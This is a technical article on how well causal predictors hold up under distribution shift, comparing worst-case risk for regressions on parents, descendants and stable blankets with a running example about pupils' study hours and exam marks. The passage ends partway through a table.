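# Worst-case risk when a causal predictor uses the wrong parent set

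## Why regression on direct causes is robust, and what the guarantee assumes

A regression model predicts an outcome $Y$ from other measured quantities, its covariates $X$. Statisticians usually judge the model on fresh data from the same source as the training data, but in use the data often come from elsewhere, such as a different hospital, a later year, or a school with a new timetable. The relation between covariates and outcome may have changed, and a model that fitted the training data closely can then predict badly. A causal predictor is a regression that uses only the direct causes of the outcome. Under certain assumptions, its average error is guaranteed to stay the same however strongly someone interferes with the covariates. But researchers seldom know the direct causes for certain, and they may not have measured some variable that affects both covariates and outcome. How large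 the error can then become depends on why the guarantee holds.

### Structural causal models, interventions and risk

The guarantee is a statement about a structural causal model, which is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. Suppose that pupils differ in their interest in a subject ($H$), their weekly hours of study ($X$), their exam mark ($Y$) and the number of university offers they later receive ($D$). Measure each as a deviation from its average, and let

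$$H = \varepsilon_H, \qquad X = H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad D = Y + \varepsilon_D,$$

where the four noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficients for $H$, $X$ and $Y$ come from an example by Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*; the pupils are only an illustration.

The causal parents of $Y$ are the variables that appear in its own equation, here hours and interest. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, likewise define causal covariates as those with a non-zero coefficient in the outcome's equation. This structural coefficient is 1 for hours of study, so an extra hour adds one mark, whatever made the pupil put in the hour. University offers are a descendant of the mark, since the mark influences them. Interest raises both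 hours and marks, so it is a hidden confounder if nobody has measured it. A regression coefficient can therefore differ from a structural one. Regressing marks on hours in these data gives a slope of 2, because the pupils who study longer are also more interested.

An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others as they were. The change can affect the descendants of the altered variable but never its parents. A school might assign hours of study by lottery, which replaces the whole equation for $X$ with a random draw. Setting a variable to a chosen value or an independent draw is called a hard intervention, or do-intervention. The school might instead add $t$ compulsory hours for everybody, so that $X = H + \varepsilon_X + t$. This is a shift intervention. Marks then rise by $t$, and so do offers.

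Under the lottery, the hidden confounder, interest, no longer affects hours. Under the new timetable, keen pupils still study more than the rest, by the same margin as before. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes $X$ independent of $H$, and confounding-preserving if $H$ still enters the equation for $X$ through the same term as in training. Some interventions do neither, such as one that makes hours strictly proportional to interest.

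The risk of a predictor under a given test distribution is its expected squared prediction error. Its worst-case risk is the largest such error over a stated set of test distributions, and the minimax predictor is the one with the smallest worst-case risk. Both depend on the choice of set. If the set contains only the training distribution, the best linear predictor is ordinary least squares, the coefficient vector with the smallest average squared error on the training data. Much work on robustness uses a ball of distributions close to the training distribution under some measure of distance. Christiansen and colleagues instead generate the set from interventions, so it can include test data very far from the training data.

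### The classical guarantee

Without the hidden confounder, the example becomes $Y = X + \varepsilon_Y$. Regressing marks on hours then recovers the coefficient 1, and the prediction error is $Y - X = \varepsilon_Y$. This error doesn't change if a school holds a lottery or adds ten hours a week, so the risk is 1 in every case.

The general argument assumes that $Y = f(X_{PA}) + \varepsilon_Y$, where $X_{PA}$ are the parents and the noise $\varepsilon_Y$ is independent of them. Because of this independence, regression on the parents recovers $f$. Interventions on the covariates do not change the equation for $Y$, so the error of $f$ is $\varepsilon_Y$ in every test distribution, and the risk is the noise variance.

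The additive form of the noise matters because a stable mechanism gives a stable error only if the spread of the noise does not depend on the covariates. Suppose that marks vary more among pupils who study long hours. The mechanism is still stable, since the distribution of marks given hours is the same in every school, but even the correct regression will make larger errors in a school that doubles everyone's hours.

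The argument so far shows that the risk is constant, but not that it is the lowest possible worst case. Rothenhäusler and colleagues derive the optimality from invariance properties of causal models that go back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1944. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) gives a modern proof. It calls a set of covariates invariant if the outcome's conditional distribution given those covariates is the same in every environment considered. The parents form such a set as long as nobody intervenes on the outcome. Theorem 1 covers all test distributions in which the outcome's conditional distribution given the invariant set is the same as in training, subject to a technical condition on densities. Over that class, regression on the invariant set attains the smallest worst-case risk of any linear predictor. An appendix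 extends the result to continuous nonlinear functions.

The proof compares regression on the invariant set with a predictor that also uses other covariates, such as the number of university offers. For any distribution in the class, it constructs a new one that keeps the joint distribution of the outcome and the invariant set but draws the remaining covariates independently of both, as if universities made offers at random. The new distribution is also in the class. Its extra covariates are pure noise, so the predictor that uses them does no better than regression on the invariant set, whose error is unchanged. Therefore, for every distribution on which the invariant regression does badly, there is another on which the other predictor does at least as badly.

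The theorem assumes that the invariance also holds in the test data, which Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call "a strong assumption that is not testable on the training data". They doubt that any useful result about unseen environments is possible without a similar assumption. The theorem's class of test distributions is also very wide. It includes cases where every covariate outside the invariant set has lost all its predictive value, so a user who will never meet such a case gives up accuracy for protection they don't need.

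### Two minimax results with a hidden confounder

Put interest back into the equation for marks, and treat it as unmeasured. Christiansen and colleagues write $Y = f(X) + \xi$, where $f$ is the causal function and $\xi$ collects the hidden confounder and the noise. In the example $f(X) = X$ and $\xi = 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, with variance 5. The causal function still has constant risk under interventions on $X$, because its error is $\xi$ and no such intervention affects $\xi$. For any other predictor $g$, the risk under an intervention $i$ splits into three parts:

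$$E_i[(Y - g(X))^2] = E_i[(f(X) - g(X))^2] + E[\xi^2] + 2E_i[\xi\,(f(X) - g(X))].$$

The squared difference between $f$ and $g$ can only add to the risk, and $E[\xi^2]$ is the same for every predictor. A rival $g$ can have lower risk than the causal function $f$ only through the product $\xi(f(X) - g(X))$, whose average may be negative. This happens when $g$ uses the covariates as a stand-in for the hidden confounder. For example, long hours suggest a keen pupil, so predicting a higher mark than the hours alone would justify lowers the risk.

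An intervention that removes confounding makes $X$ independent of $\xi$. Since $\xi$ has mean zero, the product of $\xi$ and a predictor's deviation from the causal function then averages to zero, so no predictor can have an expected squared error below $E[\xi^2]$. The causal function's error never exceeds that value under any of the interventions. This gives Proposition 3.1 of Christiansen and colleagues, which states that the causal function is a minimax solution if the set of interventions contains at least one that removes the confounding. One school with a lottery is therefore enough, however many others keep their timetables.

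The structural slope of 1 need not be the only slope that minimizes worst-case risk. If a lottery at one school assigns every pupil the average number of hours, all slopes give the same prediction there and the same risk of 5. The least-squares slope of 2 has a risk of only 3 in an unaltered school, so its worst case over the two schools is 5, the same as the structural slope's.

Proposition 3.2 assumes unlimited variation in the covariates instead of the removal of confounding. It applies to linear predictors and a set of interventions under which the smallest eigenvalue of $E[XX^\top]$ has no upper bound. That eigenvalue is the mean square of the covariates along the direction in which they vary least, so the interventions must make the covariates vary without limit in all directions at once. The causal coefficients are then the unique minimax solution. An error in the coefficients increases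 the risk by an amount that grows with the square of the covariates' size, while the benefit from using the hidden confounder grows at most in proportion to that size. The set of all shift interventions on $X$ satisfies the condition. If the model had a second covariate, unlimited shifts in hours alone would not satisfy it, because the risk from an error in the second coefficient might stay bounded.

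Interventions that change the confounder's influence are harder to handle. Christiansen and colleagues study a linear model in which the intervention makes $X$ a positive multiple of $H$, with the multiple confined to a bounded range. The structural coefficient is then not minimax, but the training data do not determine which coefficient is. For any coefficient other than the structural one, models that fit the same training data can make its risk exceed the best attainable risk by an arbitrarily large amount. Someone who does not know how the confounding will change therefore has reason to keep the structural coefficient even where it is not optimal.

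### The worst-case risk of any linear predictor

Both propositions concern the correct causal function. To see what a wrong one costs, it helps to have the worst-case risk of an arbitrary coefficient vector $b$. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, give it in closed form for the model

$$X = A + \eta, \qquad Y = \beta^\top X + \xi.$$

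Here $A$ is the shift, which differs between environments, $\eta$ is the ordinary variation of the covariates, $\beta$ holds the structural coefficients, and $\xi$ is whatever else affects the outcome. The shift is independent of $\eta$ and $\xi$, which have mean zero and the same joint distribution in every environment. $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated, as they are when there is a hidden confounder. The user supplies a matrix $M$, and the permitted shifts are those whose second moment $E[AA^\top]$ is at most $M$, meaning that the mean squared shift along any direction does not exceed the value $M$ assigns to that direction.

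The formula takes two steps to derive. The prediction error of $b$ is

$$Y - b^\top X = (\beta - b)^\top A + (\beta - b)^\top \eta + \xi.$$

Square it and take the average. Every product of $A$ with $\eta$ or $\xi$ drops out, because $A$ is independent of them and they have mean zero. What remains depends on the shift only through $E[AA^\top]$, and it is largest when $E[AA^\top] = M$. Hence

$$R_M(b) = (\beta - b)^\top(\Sigma_\eta + M)(\beta - b) + 2(\beta - b)^\top\Sigma_{\eta,\xi} + \sigma_\xi^2,$$

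where $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance matrix of $\eta$, $\Sigma_{\eta,\xi}$ its covariance with $\xi$, and $\sigma_\xi^2$ the variance of $\xi$.

- $\sigma_\xi^2$ is the risk of the structural coefficients themselves, since every other term vanishes at $b = \beta$.
- $(\beta - b)^\top\Sigma_\eta(\beta - b)$ is the cost of wrong coefficients on unshifted data.
- $2(\beta - b)^\top\Sigma_{\eta,\xi}$ is the effect of using covariates as a stand-in for the hidden confounder. It is the only term that can be negative, and it does not change with the size of the shift.
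- $(\beta - b)^\top M(\beta - b)$ is the extra cost of the worst permitted shift.

For a shift of size $t$ along a unit vector $u$, the last of these terms becomes $t^2\,(u^\top(\beta - b))^2$. The risk therefore grows with the square of the shift size, at a rate equal to the squared coefficient error along $u$. If that error is zero, the shift does not change the risk, even if $b$ is badly wrong in other directions.

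The relevant direction is that of the shift after it has propagated. If a model of marks uses both hours and university offers, a timetable change that adds $t$ hours also adds $t$ offers, so the covariates move along both axes. Kostin and colleagues build this into $A$ when they translate a structural causal model into their form. The same translation puts the outcome's own noise into $\eta$ whenever a covariate descends from the outcome. A descendant therefore makes $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlated even without a confounder, and the formula still applies unchanged.

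Minimising the formula over $b$ gives the minimax coefficients

$$b_M = \beta + (\Sigma_\eta + M)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta,\xi}.$$

With $M = 0$ this is least squares on unshifted data. As $M$ grows in every direction, $b_M$ approaches $\beta$, in line with Proposition 3.2. When $\eta$ and $\xi$ are correlated, the best predictor depends on how large the shifts can be, but if they are uncorrelated, $b_M$ equals $\beta$ for every $M$.

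### Constant risk and low risk

In the example with hidden interest, $\Sigma_\eta = 2$, $\Sigma_{\eta,\xi} = 2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2 = 5$. When the school adds $t$ hours, a slope $b$ on hours has risk $(1-b)^2(2 + t^2) + 4(1-b) + 5$, which works out as follows.

| Slope on hours of study | No shift | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (least squares on unshifted data) | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 28.00 |
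| 4/3 (minimax for shifts up to 2 hours) | 3.89 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 6.67 |
| 1 (structural coefficient) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The structural coefficient has the same risk in every column, but the slope of 4/3 has lower risk for every shift up to two hours. Least squares also has lower risk than the structural coefficient until the shift passes about 1.4 hours. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that, in general, causal coefficients can never outperform least squares on the training distribution, and that the gap may be large. In their version of the example, the training data already contain shifts of plus or minus one, and least squares yields a slope of about 1.66. This is also the minimax slope for shifts up to size one, so least squares has some robustness, up to the amount of variation in its training data. Anchor regression, the method they propose, extends this protection to larger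 but still bounded shifts.

The gain depends on knowing the limit on the shift. At five hours, the slope of 4/3 has a higher risk than the structural coefficient, and the excess grows with the square of the shift. Christiansen and colleagues prove the general result in Proposition 3.4. A minimax predictor for one set of interventions has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal function's on any smaller set, but its risk can exceed the causal function's by any amount once the test distributions leave the set. By their Proposition 3.3, if such a predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's, the mean squared difference between the two predictions is at most four times the variance of $\xi$ under every intervention in the set. Departing from the causal function therefore gains little when hidden influences on the outcome are weak.

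A user who has no idea what shifts to expect can choose a very large $M$, as Kostin and colleagues suggest, and will get close to the structural coefficients. I think the most defensible reading of the classical guarantee is therefore that it describes the right choice when the size of the coming shift has no known limit.

Several invariant sets may exist, each with its own constant level of error, so constant risk does not single out one predictor either. The parents are one such set. Another, the stable blanket, is often more accurate. It adds to the parents those children of the outcome that no intervention reaches, and those children's other parents. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore search for the invariant set with the smallest validation error, whether or not its members are causes. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) treats the choice among invariant sets as a minimax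 problem.

### Assumptions that can fail

The guarantee for a regression on supposed parents rests on five assumptions. If one of the first three fails, the risk formula still gives the resulting increase in risk. The formula does not cover failures of the other two.

- The regression includes no descendant of the outcome. An intervention on university offers changes their relation to marks, and a model that relies on offers inherits the change.
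- No parent is missing. Leaving out a parent amounts to setting its coefficient to zero, so the coefficient error for that variable is its entire structural coefficient, and shifts in it raise the risk accordingly.
- No hidden confounder links the covariates to the outcome. With one present the causal function keeps its constant risk, but least squares no longer finds it, as the slope of 2 in place of 1 illustrates.
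- Nobody intervenes on the outcome's own equation. A harder exam lowers marks at every level of study, and this alters $\xi$, which the formula holds fixed. Kostin and colleagues exclude such interventions, and they exclude interventions on the hidden confounder for the same reason.
- The functional form is correct. If the benefit of study levels off after twenty hours and no pupil in the training data studied that long, a straight line will overpredict in a school that demands thirty. Christiansen and colleagues show that exact knowledge of the causal function over the range of the training data is not enough once interventions push the covariates beyond it. Some assumption about how the function continues, such as linearity, has to fill the gap.

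## Including a descendant of the outcome

Effects are often good predictors of their causes. A doctor infers a disease from its symptoms, and someone could infer a lot about exam marks from the university offers that followed. When a regression includes a descendant of the outcome, whether an intervention harms its predictions depends on which equation the intervention alters.

### Gains and losses in the example

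Drop the hidden confounder from the example of the pupils, so that hours of study ($X$), marks ($Y$) and university offers ($D$) follow

$$Y = X + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad D = Y + \varepsilon_D,$$

where $X$ and both noise terms have variance 1. As before, regression on hours alone has risk 1. Regression on hours and offers gives the prediction $0.5X + 0.5D$, whose error is $0.5\varepsilon_Y - 0.5\varepsilon_D$. The risk is 0.5, half that of the causal predictor. Offers help because they carry information about $\varepsilon_Y$, the part of the mark that hours do not explain.

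Now suppose universities make $t$ extra offers to every pupil. The prediction rises by $0.5t$ but the mark does not change, so the risk becomes $0.5 + 0.25t^2$. This exceeds the causal predictor's risk of 1 once $|t|$ exceeds 1.41. Shifting hours by $t$ does not change the risk, because offers also rise by $t$ and the prediction rises by $0.5t + 0.5t = t$, as much as the mark.

Universities might also change how they respond to marks. If $D = kY + \varepsilon_D$, with $k = 1$ in the training data, the risk of the same prediction is

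$$\tfrac14\left[(1-k)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + (2-k)^2 + 1\right].$$

At $k = -1$, where universities favour low marks, the risk is 3.5. At $k = 1.5$, however, it falls to 0.375 because offers reflect marks more clearly. The model with offers has a lower risk than the model with hours alone as long as $k$ lies between about 0.38 and 2.62. But when $k$ differs from 1, the model with offers is also no longer protected against shifts in hours. At $k = -1$, adding $t$ hours raises the risk by a further $t^2$.

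| Change since training | Risk, hours only | Risk, hours and offers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 more hours for everybody | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 more offer for everybody | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 more offers for everybody | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 more offers for everybody | 1.00 | 6.75 |
| Offers unrelated to marks ($k = 0$) | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Offers favour low marks ($k = -1$) | 1.00 | 3.50 |

Including a descendant of the outcome can raise the average risk as well as the worst-case risk. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a child of the outcome whose coefficient, the $k$ of the example, varies at random across settings. If the coefficient has mean zero, least squares on the pooled training data does no better on average in new settings than regression on the invariant set. If the mean is not zero, the invariant regression still has lower average risk once the coefficient varies enough. In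 the example, if $k$ averages 1 in future years with standard deviation $s$, the model with offers has an average risk of $0.5 + 0.5s^2$, so the model with hours alone is better on average when $s$ is above 1.

Varied training data reduce the danger. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, work through the same model with training data from several environments, where the child shifts between environments with variance $V$. Pooled least squares then puts a weight of $1/(2+V)$ on the child and the rest on the parent. The child's weight is the 0.5 from above with no shifts and 0.25 with $V = 2$. The model does worse than hours alone once a new shift in offers exceeds $\sqrt{2+2V}$, which is 1.41 with no training shifts and 2.45 with $V = 2$. Pfister and colleagues prove for linear models that the weight on such unstable covariates goes to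 zero as the training interventions grow without limit. With finite interventions some weight remains, and a large enough shift will still make the model worse than hours alone.

### An untouched child whose other cause shifts

It would be natural to keep a descendant whenever nobody interferes with its equation. That is not quite enough. Let the number of offers also depend on the number of university places $W$, which has variance 1 and nothing to do with marks:

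$$D = Y + W + \varepsilon_D.$$

Regression on hours and offers now gives $\tfrac23X + \tfrac13D$, with risk $2/3$. If the government funds $t$ more places, the risk becomes $2/3 + t^2/9$, which exceeds the risk from regressing on hours alone once $|t|$ passes 1.73. Universities have not changed their rule for making offers, but a model without $W$ cannot distinguish offers due to a pupil's good mark from offers due to a year with many places.

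Adding the number of places, $W$, to the regression solves this. The prediction becomes $0.5X + 0.5(D - W)$, and its risk is 0.5 however many places there are. So $W$ belongs in the model even though it neither causes the mark nor predicts it on its own. If nobody recorded the number of places, a change in it would look just like a shift in offers, and the user would have to drop offers or accept the added risk.

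### The stable blanket

Pfister and colleagues turn these observations into a general rule. They start from the Markov blanket, a standard concept in graphical models, which consists of the outcome's parents, its children and the children's other parents. Once these are known, no other covariate adds information about the outcome, so the Markov blanket is the ideal set of predictors for data from a single unchanging source.

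Constructing the stable blanket starts with removing every child of the outcome whose own equation an intervention may change, and all descendants of such children. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, call the removed variables forbidden descendants. The stable blanket is the smallest set of remaining covariates given which the others provide no further information about the outcome. Theorem 3.5 of Pfister and colleagues shows that, as described earlier, this set consists of the outcome's parents, its remaining children and those children's other parents.

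If only the timetable and the number of places can change, the stable blanket of the mark is hours, offers and places. If universities can also change their rule for offers, offers can't be used, along with anything that follows from them, such as a deposit on a student room. Places drop out too, because they only helped interpret offers, and hours alone remain. The stable blanket equals the Markov blanket when there are no interventions, and shrinks to the parents when there are interventions on every variable except the outcome.

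Pfister and colleagues show that the stable blanket has the lowest mean squared error of all sets whose regression function stays the same in every environment. This error is an average over the environments, so another stable set might still do better in some of them.

### Guarantees in every environment and in the worst one

Kühne and colleagues strengthen the result. They describe prediction as a game in which a leader publishes a predictor and a follower then intervenes on certain covariates. Neither player can change the outcome's equation. The leader knows which covariates the follower can intervene on but may not know what the follower wants.

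Their Lemma 2 states that, in each allowed environment, the regression on the stable blanket has the lowest risk of all predictors that use no forbidden descendant, whatever their functional form. Given the stable blanket, the other permitted covariates do not improve the prediction, so the best prediction from all permitted covariates is the regression on the stable blanket. This regression is the same function in every environment, so it is the best one in each of them. Since the parents are never forbidden, the regression on the stable blanket does no worse than the regression on the parents in any allowed environment. The lemma holds for squared error and for any other loss whose expected value is smallest at the mean, including the usual scores for probability forecasts.

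A predictor that uses forbidden descendants can have a lower worst-case risk if the interventions are weak. When universities add or remove at most one offer, the prediction $0.5X + 0.5D$ has a worst-case risk of 0.75, compared with 1 for a prediction from hours alone. Theorem 5 gives two conditions that exclude such cases. Under either condition, the stable blanket has the smallest worst-case risk of all predictors.

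Assumption A1 requires every allowed environment to have an allowed counterpart in which the stable blanket has the same distribution and the forbidden descendants add no information about the outcome once the other covariates are known. The stable blanket then has the same risk in both environments, and no predictor can beat it in the counterpart. Any other predictor therefore does at least as badly in the counterpart as the stable blanket does in the original environment. In the example, the assumption holds if universities might hand out offers at random. An asymptotic version of the assumption also suffices. If universities can add random numbers of offers with variance $s^2$, even a predictor designed for that environment improves on hours alone by only $1/(2+s^2)$, which approaches zero as $s$ grows.

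Assumption A2 is easier to check against a causal graph. It requires that an intervention can replace all intervened children of the outcome with independent noise without changing the other equations, and that no untouched child descends from an intervened one. Kühne and colleagues give the example of a health outcome whose effects are sensor readings or questionnaires, where tampering with one reading does not alter another.

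Theorem 4 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, the nonlinear version of their minimax result, shows that every invariant set is minimax, but over a class of test distributions that depends on the set. It therefore does not show that the stable blanket, which is an invariant set, is better than other invariant sets. Suppose that only the timetable can change. Hours alone are then invariant, and so are hours and offers together. Regression on hours is minimax over a class that includes random offers, which cannot occur in this case. Regression on hours and offers is minimax over a different class, in which the distribution of the outcome given hours and offers stays the same. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either set. Kühne and colleagues first fix the class using the interventions that can actually happen, and then compare all predictors on it.

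### A forbidden descendant that still helps

Example 7 of Kühne and colleagues shows why Assumption A2 needs its condition on the graph. Let $Y$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. One of its children, $X_2$, is also 0 or 1, and the follower can make it depend on $Y$ in any way. The other child, $X_1$, equals $Y$ when $X_2 = 0$ and differs from $Y$ with probability $p < 1/2$ when $X_2 = 1$. Nobody can change the equation for $X_1$, but $X_1$ is a descendant of $X_2$, so both variables are forbidden.

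The stable blanket is therefore empty, and its predictor gives a probability of $1/2$ every time, for a mean squared error of 0.25. Yet $X_1$ predicts the outcome reliably whatever the follower does. A predictor can assign probability 1 to the outcome equalling $X_1$ when $X_2 = 0$, and probability $1-p$ when $X_2 = 1$. Its error is at most $p(1-p)$ in every environment. For $p = 0.1$ that is 0.09, about a third of the stable blanket's error.

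Something similar can happen in the linear example. Suppose that universities can change how they make offers, and that the school records points for each pupil by a fixed formula, $P = Y + D + \varepsilon_P$. Offers and points are both forbidden, so only hours can be used, with risk 1. But $P - D$ always equals the mark plus noise. If that noise has variance 1, the prediction $0.5X + 0.5(P - D)$ has risk 0.5 in every environment. Hours, offers and points do not form an invariant set, because how informative offers are about the mark depends on the universities' current rule. The predictor's risk stays low because it uses offers only to subtract their contribution to the points.

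Kühne and colleagues prove that for every graph that violates the condition, there is a model in which some predictor has lower squared error than the stable blanket in every environment considered. There are also models with the same graph in which the stable blanket is optimal, for instance when the parents determine the outcome exactly, so the graph alone does not determine whether the stable blanket is optimal.

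Searching for any function with a constant error would be an unsafe way to find these gains. In another of their examples, the outcome is pure noise with variance 1, and the same shift $\delta$ moves both its child $X_1$ and an unrelated variable $X_2$. The shift cancels in $X_1 - X_2$, so the predictor $(X_1 - X_2)/3$ has a constant risk of $2/3$ in training, compared with 1 for the stable blanket. If an intervention later replaces $X_1$ by independent noise, the risk rises to $1 + (2+\delta^2)/9$. The school's points were safe to use because nobody could change the formula for them, but here the follower can change the equation for $X_1$.

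### Selecting stable features from a graph

When the graph is known, a method published by Adarsh Subbaswamy, Peter Schulam and Suchi Saria in 2019 can recover such gains. Kühne and colleagues compare it with their own approach. The user names the mutable variables, whose equations may change arbitrarily, and the method predicts the outcome from the other covariates as if an experimenter had set the mutable variables to their observed values. In the school example, offers set by experiment would be uninformative about the mark but would still count toward the points. The resulting prediction is exactly $0.5X + 0.5(P - D)$. In Example 7, the method also gives the predictor with error at most $p(1-p)$.

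Observational data do not always determine this prediction, because the graph may contain hidden confounders. The algorithm therefore tries different sets of conditioning covariates, keeps those for which the data do determine it, and picks the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. When there are no hidden variables, the stable blanket's predictor is always among the candidates. But a low training error does not guarantee a low worst-case risk. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which the algorithm picks a predictor with mean squared error $1/4$ in training and $3/4$ in the worst allowed environment, while the stable blanket's predictor has $2/3$ in every allowed environment. This case does not satisfy the assumptions of Subbaswamy and his co-authors' optimality theorems. When the graph satisfies the condition in Assumption A2, the full version of their predictor is the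 same as the stable blanket's.

Hidden common causes also complicate the stable blanket. Kühne and colleagues extend their lemma to this case with a construction by Hanqing Xiang, but there may no longer be a single best set. In one of their models, regression on a child of the outcome has risk $1/(1+a^2)$, where $a$ is the strength of the outcome's effect on that child. Regression on a different invariant pair of covariates has risk $3/4$. At $a = 2$ the child is far better, with a risk of 0.2, but at $a = 0.5$ its risk is 0.8 and the pair is better. The graph is the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires data.

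The causal graph is often unknown. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method that requires no prior knowledge of the graph, the kind of intervention or its targets. *Few-shot Domain Adaptation by Causal Mechanism Transfer* (2020) classes this method as variable selection because it looks for a subset of covariates given which the outcome's distribution is invariant. Pfister and colleagues average the regressions on many sets that appear both stable and predictive, because a single stability test can easily go wrong. Data from the training environments can show that a descendant is unstable only if something disturbed it in those environments.

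### Unstable features and data from the new setting

A user who has some data from the new setting can keep the unstable covariates. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues propose a method for the case where a few of the new observations include the outcome. It keeps the relation between the outcome and the invariant set from the training data and treats the unstable covariates in those data as missing. An iterative algorithm then alternates between filling in the missing values and re-estimating the joint distribution of all variables. Information about how the unstable covariates relate to everything else therefore comes only from the new setting. The paper offers no guarantee for the method.

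In the example, the user can correct the predictions without any new marks. Offers minus hours averaged zero in training and average $t$ after universities make $t$ extra offers to everybody. The user can estimate $t$ from this difference and subtract it from the offers, which brings the risk back to about 0.5. The correction is right only if universities changed how they make offers, because an easier exam would raise marks and offers together and produce the same difference.

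### The case for using no descendants

One argument for using only the parents is that people respond to predictions. Kühne and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose model uses safety features, which affect the risk of a claim, and the colour of the car, which is only correlated with that risk. A driver can get a lower premium by choosing another colour without becoming less likely to claim. If the model uses only causes, the driver has to change something that affects the risk to get a lower premium.

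Kühne and colleagues give American credit scoring as a real example. Applicants could pay to become authorized users of a stranger's well-kept credit card account, whose history appeared in their record. They cite an estimate that one such account lifts 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a better credit category, although the borrowers' ability to repay is unchanged. In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that it would ignore these accounts, but after warnings that this might break lending rules, it only reduced their weight. Ignoring the accounts made no significant difference to overall accuracy but reduced accuracy for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. An authorized-user account is not necessarily an effect of repayment, but it causes the same problem as a descendant that people can manipulate.

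The stable blanket already excludes children of the outcome that people can manipulate. Its average prediction also equals the average outcome in every allowed environment. This answers much of the worry about gaming, because a population cannot raise its average prediction without raising its average outcome by the same amount. Predictions from the parents also match the outcome on average in these environments, so a follower who wants high predictions, and weighs them against what it takes to get them, chooses the same interventions under either predictor. Kühne and colleagues conclude that the leader does at least as well with the stable blanket as with the parents against such a follower, and also against one who wants to maximise the error. Their simulations and an experiment with a light tunnel are consistent with this.

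If the follower has a different aim, the order can reverse. In one of their examples, the follower wants the mean squared prediction to be small. The parents have risk $1/4$ in the first environment and $2/9$ in the second, and the stable blanket has $1/4$ and $0$. If the leader uses the parents, the follower picks the second environment and the leader's loss is $2/9$. If the leader uses the stable blanket, the follower picks the first environment and the loss is $1/4$. The leader therefore has a larger loss with the stable blanket, even though it is at least as accurate as the parents in both environments.

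I think the stronger reason to leave descendants out is doubt about future interventions. The stable blanket depends on a list of equations that nobody will change, and the list may be wrong. In the example, wrongly leaving out offers raises the risk by 0.5, whereas wrongly including them raises it by an amount that grows with the square of the shift. If offers shift by $t$ with probability $q$ and otherwise don't change, including them gives an expected risk of $0.5 + 0.25qt^2$. Using hours alone is then better once $q$ exceeds $2/t^2$, which is 50% for a shift of two offers but only 8% for a shift of five.

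## Leaving out a true cause

Leaving out a true cause may reduce accuracy by only a fixed amount, as wrongly leaving out an effect does, or it may make the error grow with the square of the next shift. The damage depends on how the missing cause relates to the remaining covariates and on whether it shifts. An analyst might drop a cause because it is expensive to record or because a selection algorithm returned too few parents.

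### Four omissions

Suppose that marks have two causes, hours of study ($X_1$) and a second variable ($X_2$), so that

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon_Y.$$

As before, noise terms and variables without causes are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Regression on both causes has risk 1 no matter how either cause changes, but the analyst regresses on hours alone.

Suppose first that $X_2$ is sleep before the exam and is independent of hours of study. The slope on hours is then 1, the structural value, and the risk is 2 because the effect of sleep becomes part of the noise. The risk stays at 2 if everybody studies $t$ hours more. If the school moves the exam to the afternoon and everybody sleeps $t$ hours longer, marks rise by $t$ but the predictions don't change, so the risk becomes $2 + t^2$.

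Now let $X_2$ be the number of practice papers a pupil completes, with $X_2 = X_1 + \varepsilon_2$, so that $X_2$ is a mediator, a variable through which hours affect marks. An extra hour adds one mark directly and another through the papers. The slope is therefore 2, which is twice the structural coefficient but equals the full effect of an hour, and the risk stays at 2 when the school adds hours. The risk rises to $2 + t^2$ if teachers give every pupil $t$ more papers. If they instead hand out papers at random, so that $X_2$ becomes independent noise with variance 1, an extra hour adds only one mark and the risk is 3. Adding $t$ hours would then raise the risk to $3 + t^2$.

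The third possibility is that the omitted variable is a common cause. Let $X_2$ be interest in the subject, with $X_1 = X_2 + \varepsilon_1$. The fitted slope is 1.5, because pupils with longer hours tend to be more interested, and the risk is 1.5. When the school adds $t$ hours, predictions rise by $1.5t$ but marks rise by only $t$, so the risk becomes $1.5 + 0.25t^2$. With the structural slope of 1, the risk would stay at 2. But if interest itself rises by $t$, hours also rise by $t$ and marks rise by $2t$. The slope of 1.5 then underpredicts the rise in marks by $0.5t$, and the structural slope underpredicts it by $t$. A slope of 2 would keep the risk constant under shifts in interest, but no slope on hours alone keeps it constant under both changes.

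Finally, let $X_2$ be the quality of teaching, which sets how much an hour of study is worth:

$$Y = (1 + X_2)X_1 + \varepsilon_Y.$$

A variable that changes the effect of another cause is called an effect modifier, and the correct model includes the product of the two causes. Regression on study hours alone has slope 1. If teaching improves by $t$, the true slope becomes $1 + t$ and the risk of that regression is $1 + \mathrm{Var}(X_1)(1 + t^2)$. The loss is larger where pupils differ more in how long they study.

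Magliacane and colleagues split the error from using a reduced set into two parts. Incomplete-information bias is the difference, in the new setting, between the best prediction from all covariates and the best prediction from the retained ones. Transfer bias is the difference between the best prediction from the retained covariates in the new setting and the one learned in training. Under squared loss, the risk is the sum of the mean squares of these two parts and the noise variance of 1. The sum has no cross term between the two parts because incomplete-information bias is uncorrelated with every function of the retained covariates, including transfer bias.

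| Omitted cause | Change since training | Incomplete information | Transfer | Risk |
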